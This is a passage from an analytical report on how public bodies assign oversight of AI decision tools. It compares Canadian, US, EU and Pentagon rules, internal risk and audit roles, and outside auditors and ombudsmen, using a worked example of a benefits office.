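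Other requirements depend on the system's impact level, which the department finds by completing a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and a system's percentage score determines its level. The 2023 version of the Directive attached these requirements to each level:

| Level | Score | Who must approve the system | Who may take the final decision | Staff training |
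|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Nobody | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Nobody | The system | Written documentation |
| III, high | 51–75% | The deputy head, the department's most senior official | A person | Documentation and a course |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | A person | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |

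Suppose the invented benefits office were part of the Canadian government and its tool scored 96 points, or 57 per cent. That score would put it at level III. The deputy head would have to approve the tool before launch, and caseworkers would have to complete a course first and then make every final decision.

The questionnaire has another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. A system that earns at least 80 per cent of these points gets a 15 per cent reduction in its risk score. With 62 safeguard points instead of 61, the benefits tool's score would fall from 96 to 81.6, or 48 per cent, and it would drop from level III to level II. The deputy head would then not have to approve the tool, and a person would not have to decide each claim, because of a single point, perhaps for a better audit trail. The reduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but in a borderline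 case it also removes these two important ones.

A department's ignorance can also lower the level. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but incautious for questions about risk, because harms it doesn't know about are left out of the score. If 12 of the benefits tool's 96 points depended on harms that the office had never investigated, the tool would score 84, just under 50 per cent, and would again be in level II.

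Two requirements make such scoring easier to challenge. Departments must publish the assessment results, and under the 2023 text at least one qualified expert had to review any system at level II or above. That text was less clear about stopping a system than about starting one, because it required the responsible official to monitor results but did not specify who had to halt the system if they were bad.

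The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability". The draft that officials had circulated, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), suggests what they intended. Under this draft, the responsible official would personally approve the impact assessment. The official would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, the official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the Directive's requirements. The duty to record overrides would make something like office B's log compulsory.

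The final wording may differ from the draft, but the Secretariat confirms on the assessment tool's page, updated in May 2026, that departments must now approve their assessments as well as review them. According to The Button Newsletter, a consultancy's newsletter, systems that predated the amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

Other officials in Canadian departments could also claim to lead on AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* recommends that chief data officers take a leading role in AI adoption and governance, while chief information officers remain responsible for managing IT, information and data. A caseworker who noticed the arrears fault could reasonably take it to either of them or to the assistant deputy minister, so the department would need to tell her which one could suspend the tool.

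### The United States: signing for the risk

US federal agencies follow a memorandum known as M-25-21. In this document, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agency heads to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees how agencies are run. In large agencies the chief AI officer must be a senior executive, and in every agency the officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or equivalent.

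The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that this includes AI used as a principal basis for deciding who gets federal benefits. Human review doesn't exempt a system, even if, as in the benefits office, a caseworker signs every decision. The office could still argue that the tool's recommendation was not a *principal* basis for the decisions. An official would have to submit that argument in writing to the chief AI officer, who could reject it and apply the rules.

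Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its effects. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments and signs. For the benefits tool, a reviewer might write that nobody had tested it on lump-sum wages. An official who signed below that comment could not later say she had not been told about the gap. However, the memo does not give the reviewer a veto.

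In Canada, a department's head or ministers approve riskier systems. Vought instead told US agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encouraged them to choose officials who answer for the programme's results. An official who runs a benefits programme probably knows more about checking payslips than a deputy secretary does. But she may also be counting on the tool to reduce her backlog, which gives her a reason to accept a risk that falls mainly on claimants.

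Only the chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can also go ahead without the full requirements if the officer certifies them.

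Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum requirements, and they must safely stop using any that don't. This rule about stopping is stronger than the one in Canada's 2023 text. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies have followed it, because the memo does not require agencies to publish the test results and impact assessments for each system. Agencies must publish other documents, including compliance plans, inventories of their AI uses, and summaries of their waivers and classification decisions.

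Oversight also depends heavily on how agencies classify their systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not class its chat tools as high-impact, so the April deadline did not apply to them. The memo's definition of AI leaves out some systems, including any that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Canada's Directive, though, explicitly covers rules-based systems.

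Chief AI officers also have to promote the technology they help oversee. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that a fact sheet on the memo described them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An officer whose success depends on how quickly her agency adopts AI may find it awkward to refuse a waiver or reclassify a popular tool as high-impact. The three lines model, which separates the people who run an activity from those who check it, is meant to avoid this conflict.

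### The European Union: strong duties that start late

Two articles of the EU's AI Act divide responsibility for oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the body that uses it. High-risk systems include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That body must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

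On paper, these articles come closer than the Canadian or US rules to passing down all four things together. A caseworker needs both training and authority to satisfy Article 26. The word "support" could include time, although the Act sets no minimum and leaves public bodies free to organise their own resources.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the category of systems that includes benefits tools. It attributes the postponement mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

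If the benefits office were in an EU country and had launched its tool in 2025, it would have no duties under Article 26 until August 2030 as long as it left the design unchanged. At its usual rate of 40 a month, office A would wrongly refuse about 1,280 people between December 2027 and August 2030. Those people would still have other protections, such as the right to appeal. But an office that wanted to delay the new duties would have a reason not to redesign its tool, even if the tool needed it.

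The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. The Act had required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The change was partly a response to the burden on small companies, but it also applies to public bodies that could do more. Article 26's stricter duty to train staff does not yet apply.

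The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Named owner | Power to stop | Time and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive, 2023 version | The assistant deputy minister running the programme | Senior approval before launch at levels III and IV; nobody specified for a running system | More training at higher levels |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The official who signs for the risk; the chief AI officer for waivers | The agency must stop high-impact uses that don't comply | Periodic training on the particular system |
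| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The people assigned to oversight | Overseers can halt the system; the public body must suspend it if it presents a risk | Competence, training and support |

None of the three sets a minimum time for checking a case. A single figure would make little sense, since a housing claim and a border check are very different tasks. The rules could instead require each public body to measure how long a proper check takes and compare that with the time its quotas allow.

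### The Pentagon: central guidance, delegated work

The US Department of Defense has had longer than most public bodies to try passing responsibility for AI down through a large organisation. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and by February 2026 it reported 378 uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed how the department puts its principles into practice.

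The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides central policy and guidance. The department's components, such as the military services and defence agencies, do most of the work to implement them. A 2022 plan assigned 64 lines of effort to different parts of the department and left the components to find the money, staff and expertise for their share. According to officials in the CDAO's office, one of the first tasks finished was appointing leads for "Responsible AI", the department's name for this work.

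The components had named leads early on, but GAO found that the CDAO still faced problems with its workforce and collaboration. GAO recommended that the CDAO act on the staff needs of its Responsible AI work and define who does what in the forum that discusses Responsible AI problems, and how often the forum meets. A lead who finds a problem that affects other components needs a forum that works, because she can't give orders outside her own component.

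In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO itself down a level, placing it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Since December 2021 the post had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, and through the deputy to the secretary. In the earlier example of warnings moving up a chain, 70 per cent got through each step. At that rate, the extra step would reduce the share of the CDAO's warnings that reach the secretary from 49 to 34 per cent. The move could also help, since the under secretary's staff may understand the technology better than the deputy secretary's. But the CDAO has to influence components that don't report to it, and being further from the top probably makes that harder.

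In January 2026 the secretary also changed the department's priorities, issuing a strategy that told it to speed up its use of AI and become an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy defined Responsible AI as using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Before a component's lead asks for more testing time, she now has to reconcile that request with the secretary's instruction to move faster.

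GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. Auditors usually do this after their own recommendations have not led to enough action. The Pentagon's experience fits what the UK interviewees described, in that guidance and job titles were in place well before the people and arrangements needed to make them effective. However, the Pentagon is an unusual body, and many of its systems have little in common with a benefits tool.

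### Whether one named official is enough

Most of these rules rely on naming somebody. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to tell who is responsible (the "problem of many hands"), so a parliamentary committee investigating 960 wrongful refusals might not know whom to call first. If an official has signed, the committee can start with her. Knowing that she could be called may also lead her to ask harder questions before she signs. A caseworker who finds a fault also knows where to send a warning.

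The objection is that the named person may not control what she has to answer for. Suppose the benefits office names its director of housing support as the owner of the tool. She can suspend it for claims with arrears, but only the contracts manager can require the supplier to repair it, and only the finance director can fund the extra 367 hours of checking each month. If the committee holds her responsible for all 960 refusals, it punishes her partly for other people's decisions and gives those people less reason to make better ones. Green's worry that human oversight shifts blame to frontline staff also applies to managers like her.

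The office could name its head instead, since she has authority over the supplier's contract, the budget and the staff. But she is briefed on the office as a whole and rarely sees a payslip. Naming someone more senior usually brings more control but less knowledge, so the right level depends on which of the two is scarcer. The director of housing support is probably the better choice for a minor fault in one benefit, while the head is the better choice for deciding whether to use the tool at all.

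Robodebt suggests that making even a very senior person responsible is not enough to prevent harm. Everyone knew who ran the payments department, which made it easier for investigators to hold her to the public service's code of conduct afterwards, but Colleen Taylor's warning to her while the scheme was running did not end the income averaging.

Australia's later rules for AI partly separate responsibility for implementing the policy from responsibility for individual uses of AI. Since September 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s policy has required federal agencies to designate accountable officials, who answer for how their agency implements the policy and report new high-risk uses to the DTA. These officials are not answerable for the results of every system. An official could meet all her duties, including publishing a statement on how the agency uses AI, while a benefits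 tool kept misreading arrears. A revised policy added accountable owners for individual uses of AI within its scope in December 2025. This makes it clearer whom to ask about a particular tool, but the owner still needs the power and budget to change it.

A public body can test an appointment before anything goes wrong by listing the actions that would reduce harm and who can order each one. If the named owner can order only some of them, the body can give her more power or name someone else for the rest. It can also require a written answer whenever she asks for something she can't order herself. Neither M-25-21 nor the 2023 version of Canada's Directive requires such a record. In the benefits office, the record would show that the director of housing support had asked for 367 hours of checking and the finance director had refused, so the committee would know to question them both.

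## Risk officers, compliance staff and internal auditors

If a finance director refuses to pay for 367 hours of checking, somebody still has to ask what will happen to claimants with wage arrears. In a large public body, this is usually the job of risk officers, compliance staff and internal auditors, who neither decide claims nor run the office. The three lines model is a common way to divide the work between them and the managers they monitor.

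### Owning, challenging and auditing a risk

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) traces the popularity of the three lines model to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which bank regulators began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes the best-known version and says it applies to all organisations. The IIA revised this version in July 2026 but kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

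Suppose the invented benefits office has a board, appointed by the regional council. The model would then look like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do about the AI tool | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Director of housing support, team managers, caseworkers | Own the risk: run the tool, decide how staff use it and deal with its faults | The head of the office, who reports to the board |
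| Second line | Risk officer, compliance officer | Advise the first line, monitor its work and challenge it | The head, and sometimes the board directly |
| Third line | Internal auditor | Check independently whether the other two lines' arrangements work | The board |
| Governing body | The board | Decide how much risk is acceptable, provide resources and oversee everyone else | The council and the public |

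Owning a risk means being responsible for managing it. The director of housing support can ask the risk officer for help, but she can't hand over that responsibility. If the risk officer finds nothing wrong with the tool and it then fails, the director still has to explain the failure.

The internal auditor is independent of management because she answers to the board, which hires and dismisses her, approves her work plan and meets her without managers present. She makes no management decisions, so she never has to audit her own. Outside auditors can add a further check. Risk and compliance staff are less independent because their advice feeds into management's decisions, and the IIA accepts that they are "never fully independent from management".

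This arrangement doesn't suit some public bodies. If a body has no board separate from its management, the internal auditor may have to report to the person whose decisions she is checking.

### One assessment, from first draft to audit

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out whom a system could harm and what to do about it. Canada's version is a scored questionnaire. The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is meant for discussion among people with different expertise, who weigh an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on fundamental rights. The organisation then decides whether to use the algorithm, change it or drop it.

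Suppose the benefits office carries out an assessment of this kind before it launches its tool.

The director of housing support commissions and owns the assessment. A project manager drafts it after three meetings with two caseworkers, a lawyer, a data analyst and one of the supplier's engineers. An official from another department chairs the meetings because she has no stake in the launch. According to the draft, the supplier tested the tool on 500 past claims and it got 15 wrong. That error rate of 3 per cent is below the office's limit of 5 per cent.

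The risk officer asks to see the 15 errors sorted by type of income. Ten of them are claims with arrears. A random sample of 500 claims would contain about that many, and the tool got every arrears claim wrong. The risk officer can't stop the launch, but she writes her objection into the document and the director has to answer it. The director orders caseworkers to decide arrears claims without the tool until the supplier repairs it, and sets a deadline of 1 March.

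*Following up.* In March the supplier reports that it has fixed the fault. The compliance officer has the ten claims run through the tool again, sees ten correct recommendations and closes the action. Caseworkers start using the tool for arrears.

*Auditing.* In June the supplier releases a new version, which brings the fault back. Nobody reopens the assessment. The project manager has left, and the director assumes that the compliance officer is watching for updates. In December the internal auditor picks this assessment as one of six to examine. She compares the version number in the document with the version in use and sees that they differ. She asks for the ten claims to be run again, and all ten fail.

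Caseworkers catch half of the 80 faulty refusals each month, so the office has wrongly refused about 240 people since June. The auditor tells the head that day. In her report to the board, she raises the broader problem that the office has no rule for reopening an assessment when a supplier changes a tool. The board can require such a rule for every tool the office uses.

Real public bodies have had trouble with the details this example depends on. Straatman, Muis and colleagues guided 15 pilots of the Dutch assessment, mostly in municipalities, provinces and national agencies, and reported the results in *FRAIA in action* (2024). Some participants did not know when an answer was good enough, and organisations struggled to bring everyone they needed into the discussions. The researchers concluded that an organisation should settle at the start who has commissioned the assessment, who owns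 the document and what it is for. They also recommended version control, central storage and updating the assessment as the project changes.

Participants who had doubted the exercise came to think well of it, and many valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together. But the organisations had volunteered, and one of the report's authors had helped to design the assessment. The organisers also struggled to fill places, partly because of staff shortages, so the pilots probably attracted bodies with more interest or time than most.

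Straatman and colleagues wanted the assessment to help people talk openly about ethical problems, and warned against using it as a review tool or a box to tick. But an auditor needs a document with definite answers, names and dates, and a project team may be less open about its doubts if it expects her to read them. The Dutch government has since given the assessment a legal use. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), a simplified version of the assessment (IAMA is its Dutch abbreviation) marks the questions that help public bodies meet the EU AI Act's requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights. The government still describes it as a tool for dialogue. A benefits office could keep both uses by writing the auditor a short record of decisions and actions that leaves out the discussion.

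### What Dutch officials reported in 2024

*Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice* (Sattlegger and Bharosa, 2024) gives an early picture of how the lines divide this work in practice. Between February and May 2024, the researchers surveyed people responsible for AI risks in Dutch public bodies, including risk managers, auditors, ethics advisers and chief information officers. Seventy-two people started the survey and 54 completed at least 70 per cent of it. The researchers also carried out 11 interviews.

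Almost everyone, 94 per cent, thought that public bodies should include ethical risks in their risk management. Only 18 per cent agreed that their own organisation dealt with the ethical risks of AI adequately. Answers about particular duties were mostly negative too:

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: the duties of identifying and reducing ethical risks are clearly assigned to an algorithm's owner, user and developer | 63% | 20% | 17% |
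| First line: it is clear who starts and carries out impact assessments | 43% | 15% | 41% |
| Second line: it is clear who oversees the assessments and judges their quality | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Second line: it is clear whom to ask for advice | 53% | 22% | 24% |
| Third line: we conduct independent audits of risk management | 64% | 14% | 23% |

Respondents were more likely to know who starts an assessment than who judges its quality, and there was confusion about who acts on the results. In the benefits office, the project manager would record the arrears fault in the assessment, but nobody would fix it.

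These percentages correspond to about 45 answers per question, so the 63 per cent is 29 people and the 64 per cent is 28. Sattlegger and Bharosa found respondents through their professional networks and the contacts of people in them, and they say nobody should generalise from the results. Fewer than one in ten respondents represented municipalities, which run many welfare services. The survey was anonymous, so several people may have described the same organisation.

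The paper's summary of its results is also hard to reconcile with the table. Sattlegger and Bharosa conclude that duties are clearer in the first line than in the other two, and give the example of developers checking their systems for bias. But the general statement about first-line duties drew roughly as much disagreement as the one about audits. Developers may know that they must check for bias while nobody knows who handles the other risks.

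About 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation already used the three lines model, mainly for privacy and data security. Several added that it "exists on paper" but isn't properly applied. When the researchers asked people to place the actors in their organisation on a diagram of the model, the answers differed widely, as did their diagrams of an ideal arrangement.

The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports the closest later data, from a much larger but less specific survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals worldwide in late 2025. About 72 per cent said their organisation used the model to separate risk staff from auditors, and 53 per cent said internal audit's role was well understood or fully part of how the organisation was governed. Only about 11 per cent of respondents worked in government, and the survey had no question about who assesses AI systems,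 so it can't show whether Dutch public bodies have assigned these duties more clearly since 2024.

### When staff improvise

Staff often have to do oversight work before anyone has decided whose job it is. Gagua (2025), in *Improvising Accountability*, observed this inside a Dutch regulatory agency that was developing AI systems to help target its inspections. Over a year and a half, she held 15 interviews with data scientists, inspectors, subject experts and managers, attended five meetings and read internal documents such as bias assessments. She focused on how staff decided what to disclose and explain about two systems, an older inspection model and an algorithm still in development.

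One manager told her, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it." When teams had no procedure, they wrote their own guidelines and changed them as they learned. A data scientist described building an explanation tool with SHAP values, which estimate how much each factor contributed to a prediction. The team later realised that most users did not understand the values. Another participant said that staff sometimes "had to go with what felt right" because a decision could not wait for a formal process.

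Gagua argues that such improvisation shows resilience and practical wisdom, not failure. In her view, it is how staff manage to act responsibly when their institution has given them no rules. She questions "maturity models", which rate an organisation more highly as its procedures become more formal.

The SHAP example supports her. If a rule had required the team to provide an explanation, the tool would have satisfied it, and a compliance officer could have marked it as met. The team paid attention to users and so found out that the explanation didn't work.

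But improvisation can hide a gap from people who could close it. Suppose the project manager in the benefits office had noticed that nobody was responsible for updates, and had started testing each new version herself. The tool would have stayed safe while she was there, and the auditor would have found nothing wrong. When she left, the tests would have stopped, and nobody would have known to replace them. Similarly, the caseworkers' careful corrections in office A made the arrears fault harder for the head of the office to see.

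It matters whether staff report the improvised solution to someone who can make it a rule or pay for it. If the project manager tells the risk officer that she tests updates because nobody else does, the officer can propose making that testing a rule. Gagua's findings are preliminary and come from one agency, so they can't show how often this happens. Gagua also doesn't report whether the improvised decisions turned out well, which would help to show whether they deserve the trust she places in them.

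### Telling the lines apart

The three lines model depends on people knowing which line they are in. The IIA describes the lines as roles rather than departments, and allows one team or even one person to combine first- and second-line roles. Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that it no longer shows who belongs in it. An information security team, for example, runs its own safeguards and also advises and challenges others.

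Internal audit has also become less separate from risk management and compliance. In the IIA's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents said that their head of internal audit also had second-line duties, most often running the organisation's risk management. One in five thought that shared duties put the auditors' independence at risk. Many of the others were auditors judging their own independence, though they may be right that it is not at risk. The IIA requires safeguards in such cases. For instance, an auditor should not give assurance about work for which she was recently responsible.

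Some Dutch public bodies have data ethics commissions of outside experts, which they place in the third line because the commissions are independent of management. Sattlegger and Bharosa found that these commissions both advise projects and supervise how the organisation handles risks, and that their members were unsure of their role. A commission that advised the benefits office to launch its tool would find it awkward to report a year later that the launch was a mistake.

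For a single assessment, which line a reviewer is in matters less than whether she is checking her own work. If the benefits office has only one risk officer and she helps to write the assessment, she can't also be its independent reader. A small office could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring authority. Similarly, Straatman and colleagues suggest a government-wide pool of people trained to lead the meetings.

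### The skill and standing to object

To ask her seemingly simple question about the 15 errors, the risk officer needed to know that an average can hide a group for which the tool always fails. She then needed access to the test results to get an answer, and enough standing to make the director respond.

Schuett cites critics of the model who doubt that second-line staff usually have these advantages. In finance, such staff have often lacked the expertise to challenge the people taking risks and have worked too closely with them. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A summary from the project manager stating that the error rate was 3 per cent and within the limit would have been accurate and would have given the risk officer little reason to object.

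The Dutch interviews and survey responses point to similar weaknesses. Many organisations had appointed an ethics officer or wanted one. The role requires technical, ethical and organisational knowledge. These officers stressed that they gave advice, and they avoided supervising anyone. The experts who supported them often worked as an informal group and had their main jobs elsewhere. Some bodies instead gave the work to privacy or data officers, and the privacy officers tended to put privacy ahead of other values. In the benefits office, a privacy officer might confirm that the tool can lawfully use earnings records but not check whether it reads them correctly.

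Giving these staff standing is harder than training them. One survey respondent wrote that directors all value ethics when nothing is at stake, but that "it's the first thing to fall apart" once other interests are involved.

Giving the risk officer a veto would strengthen her position but move her into the first line, where Schuett places compliance staff who have the power to decide. She would share responsibility for every launch she allowed, and somebody else would then have to challenge her. Marks, by contrast, sees risk staff mainly as people who help managers make good decisions. That role could make managers more willing to consult them, but it gives claimants little protection from a director determined to launch.

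A public body could choose something in between, giving the risk officer the right to see the underlying test results, receive a written answer to each objection and take unresolved objections to the board. The IIA's model allows this kind of direct reporting line. If she took many objections to the board, managers might become wary of showing her early drafts, so she would have to choose which objections were worth raising there.

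### Whether more lines mean more safety

Suppose a reviewer who knows she is the only check catches half of the serious faults in impact assessments. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would miss only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose each of them relaxes because there are two others, and catches only 20 per cent. The share of faults that all three miss is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent,

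slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. For three lines to do better than one in this example, each has to catch at least 21 per cent of the faults. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If the supplier's test data had contained no lump-sum wages, the director, the risk officer and the auditor could all have read the results carefully and missed the arrears fault.

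Respondents to the IIA's 2025 survey mentioned this kind of reliance, including an attitude that "audit will catch it". That attitude is especially risky because internal audit often comes last. In the example, the auditor caught the fault only after six months of wrongful refusals.

The audit profession nevertheless encourages each line to rely to some extent on the others' work. Under its standards, heads of internal audit should consider relying on other reviewers' work, partly to avoid duplication. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), from the IIA's bulletin Tone at the Top, recommends that risk, compliance and audit staff coordinate their reports, and cites a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which only 9 per cent said their organisation had a mature system for doing so. Coordination can reveal risks that nobody covers, and a public body with a small budget can't afford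 to do everything three times. But it is dangerous to share conclusions as well as facts. The auditor can safely use the risk officer's list of AI tools to help choose what to examine, provided that she still has the ten claims run again instead of accepting the compliance officer's decision to close the action.

There is very little evidence on whether the model reduces harm. Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk in any industry, and the closest evidence he found concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not had an audit. The audits may have reduced the risk or just reassured the managers. Schuett also notes that the model failed to prevent past scandals and crises, but he treats this as weak evidence against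 it, because the organisations involved may have applied it badly.

### Paperwork and judgement

Each line relies on documents from the others, and staff can end up producing these documents instead of doing the work they are supposed to record. In the benefits office, the project manager could complete every section of the assessment, the risk officer could comment, the director could reply and the compliance officer could close the action. The auditor could then confirm that all four had done so, and the file would be complete even if nobody had run any claims through the repaired tool.

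Schuett replies to critics that organisations without such a model have a more basic problem, because nobody may be responsible for a particular risk, or two teams may each believe the other is dealing with it. Systematically assigning the roles exposes these gaps, and internal audit then looks for any that remain. He was writing about AI companies rather than governments, and he says his argument is theoretical. He also accepts that the model is not enough without able and willing staff.

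The Dutch research gives this reply some support. Gagua's manager and the agency's lawyers had the misunderstanding that Schuett describes, and they would probably have discovered it if someone had made them write down who was responsible for the risk documentation. Sattlegger and Bharosa used the model to map duties in public bodies and found several that nobody clearly held.

Filling those gaps with names doesn't show whether the people named are doing the work well. The chart would look the same if the risk officer signed the cover page without studying the test results. An internal auditor can learn more by counting how many of the office's last twenty assessments led someone to change, delay or abandon a system. If none did, every project may have been sound, but more likely the assessments had no influence on decisions.

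Sattlegger and Bharosa point out that even a well-run version of the model leaves out citizens and deals poorly with risks that spread across several public bodies, because its lines describe relations inside one organisation. In the example, the project manager, risk officer, compliance officer and auditor never spoke to a claimant. Anyone the office wrongly refused in June could have shown them a payslip with five months' wages, half a year before the auditor compared the version numbers.

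## Auditors, ombudsmen, regulators and elected bodies

If a benefits office wrongly refuses a woman's claim, she can take her payslip to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a councillor. None of them chose the AI tool or needs it to clear a backlog, so they have little reason to defend it. But they know far less about it than the office does.

### Who can start, see and compel

Outside bodies differ in what allows them to start an inquiry, which records they may see and what they can make a public body do. The details vary between countries, but this is the usual pattern:

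| Body | What starts an inquiry | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Its own programme of work, sometimes a request from parliament | Accounts, files and systems of the bodies it audits | Little directly; it reports to parliament or the council |
| Ombudsman | A complaint, or the ombudsman's own decision | Files and explanations from officials | Usually nothing; the ombudsman recommends and publishes |
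| Data protection authority | A complaint, a report of a data breach or its own decision | Personal data and how the body uses them | It can order a body to stop using data, and in some countries fine it |
| AI regulator under the EU's AI Act | A complaint, a report of an incident or its own checks | Technical documents, test data and occasionally source code | Correction or withdrawal of the system |
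| Court or tribunal | Somebody brings a case | What the parties submit, and what it orders them to disclose | It can overturn a decision and order a remedy |
| Parliament or local council | Members' questions, press reports, findings from other bodies | Answers and papers from ministers or the local executive | Changes to laws and budgets, and sometimes the removal of political leaders |

Auditors can investigate without a complaint but mostly can't order anyone to act. Courts can give orders, but only after someone sues. Regulators can investigate unprompted and give orders, though only within the law they enforce. In the benefits office, a tribunal would read one woman's payslip and grant her claim, with no reason to ask how many other claimants had received arrears. An auditor might find all 480 claims that office A wrongly refused in a year but be unable to pay any of those claimants.

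Findings have to pass from one outside body to another. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms, describes how this should work in *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025). Elected representatives set limits on how public bodies use algorithms, and those bodies disclose what they use. Auditors, ombudsmen and the media investigate independently and report back to the representatives, who can then change the limits.

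### When people don't know to complain

An ombudsman who waits for complaints learns only of problems that somebody recognises. Suppose half of the 480 people realise that their refusal is wrong, and one in five of those complains to the ombudsman, making 48 complaints. If the refusal letter doesn't mention the tool, perhaps one complainant in ten suspects that software played a part. About five complaints mention it, and the ombudsman's staff file the other 43 under something like "income wrongly assessed". An ombudsman who receives thousands of complaints a year about many public bodies could easily settle all 48 individually without noticing that they share a cause.

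Some errors produce no complaints. Few people object when a tool wrongly grants them money, and the owner of a dangerous kitchen won't complain that an algorithm left it off the inspector's list. Prisoners may object to a high risk score, but they can't compare it with other prisoners' scores to see whether the formula is wrong. The Dutch probation service relied on faulty algorithms to assess whether prisoners were likely to reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

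Routine inspection avoids this problem because the inspector chooses what to examine, such as a random sample of refusals or a tool from a list. But the inspector can't pick a tool that is missing from the list, and a fault that begins the week after a visit can last until the next one.

Complaints and inspections also compete for the same staff. In its annual report for 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said it had dealt with more than 7,500 complaints and almost 40,000 reports of data breaches. It had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI, and could not start enough investigations on its own initiative.

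Telling people about the tool would make complaints more useful. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, public bodies that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell them so. A claimant who knows about the tool still can't see that it misread her wages, but the ombudsman's staff would have a reason to group her complaint with others about the same tool.

### Counting the Dutch government's AI systems

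The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, carried out a broad inquiry that did not depend on complaints. It asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and published the results in October 2024 in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer in use.

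The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

That last figure is less alarming than it seems because, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes, not every AI system has to be in the register. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens. Still, an outsider who used the register to decide what to investigate would have had very few systems to choose from.

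The count of 433 also includes only systems that the organisations knew about and reported. NL Times (2024) notes that the study left out officials' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT, as well as military and intelligence systems. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, pointed out that organisations assess the risk of their own systems and have an incentive to choose "minimal risk" because that rating carries fewer requirements. Finding out how many ratings are too low would require examining the systems themselves.

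The Court also audits individual systems. Rijkswaterstaat, the national roads and waterways agency, uses AI to advise on where to station road officers so that they reach incidents quickly. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the Court found that the agency knew too little about the model's accuracy to say how much the system had sped up the handling of incidents.

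In May 2025, the Court reported on an algorithm at Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays childcare benefit. The algorithm, Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), identifies parents who may later have to repay large sums, so that staff can help them report changes in their income in time. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help, most of them found through the algorithm. The Court identified serious flaws and was also concerned that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, because colleagues who looked for fraud could read the advisers' notes.

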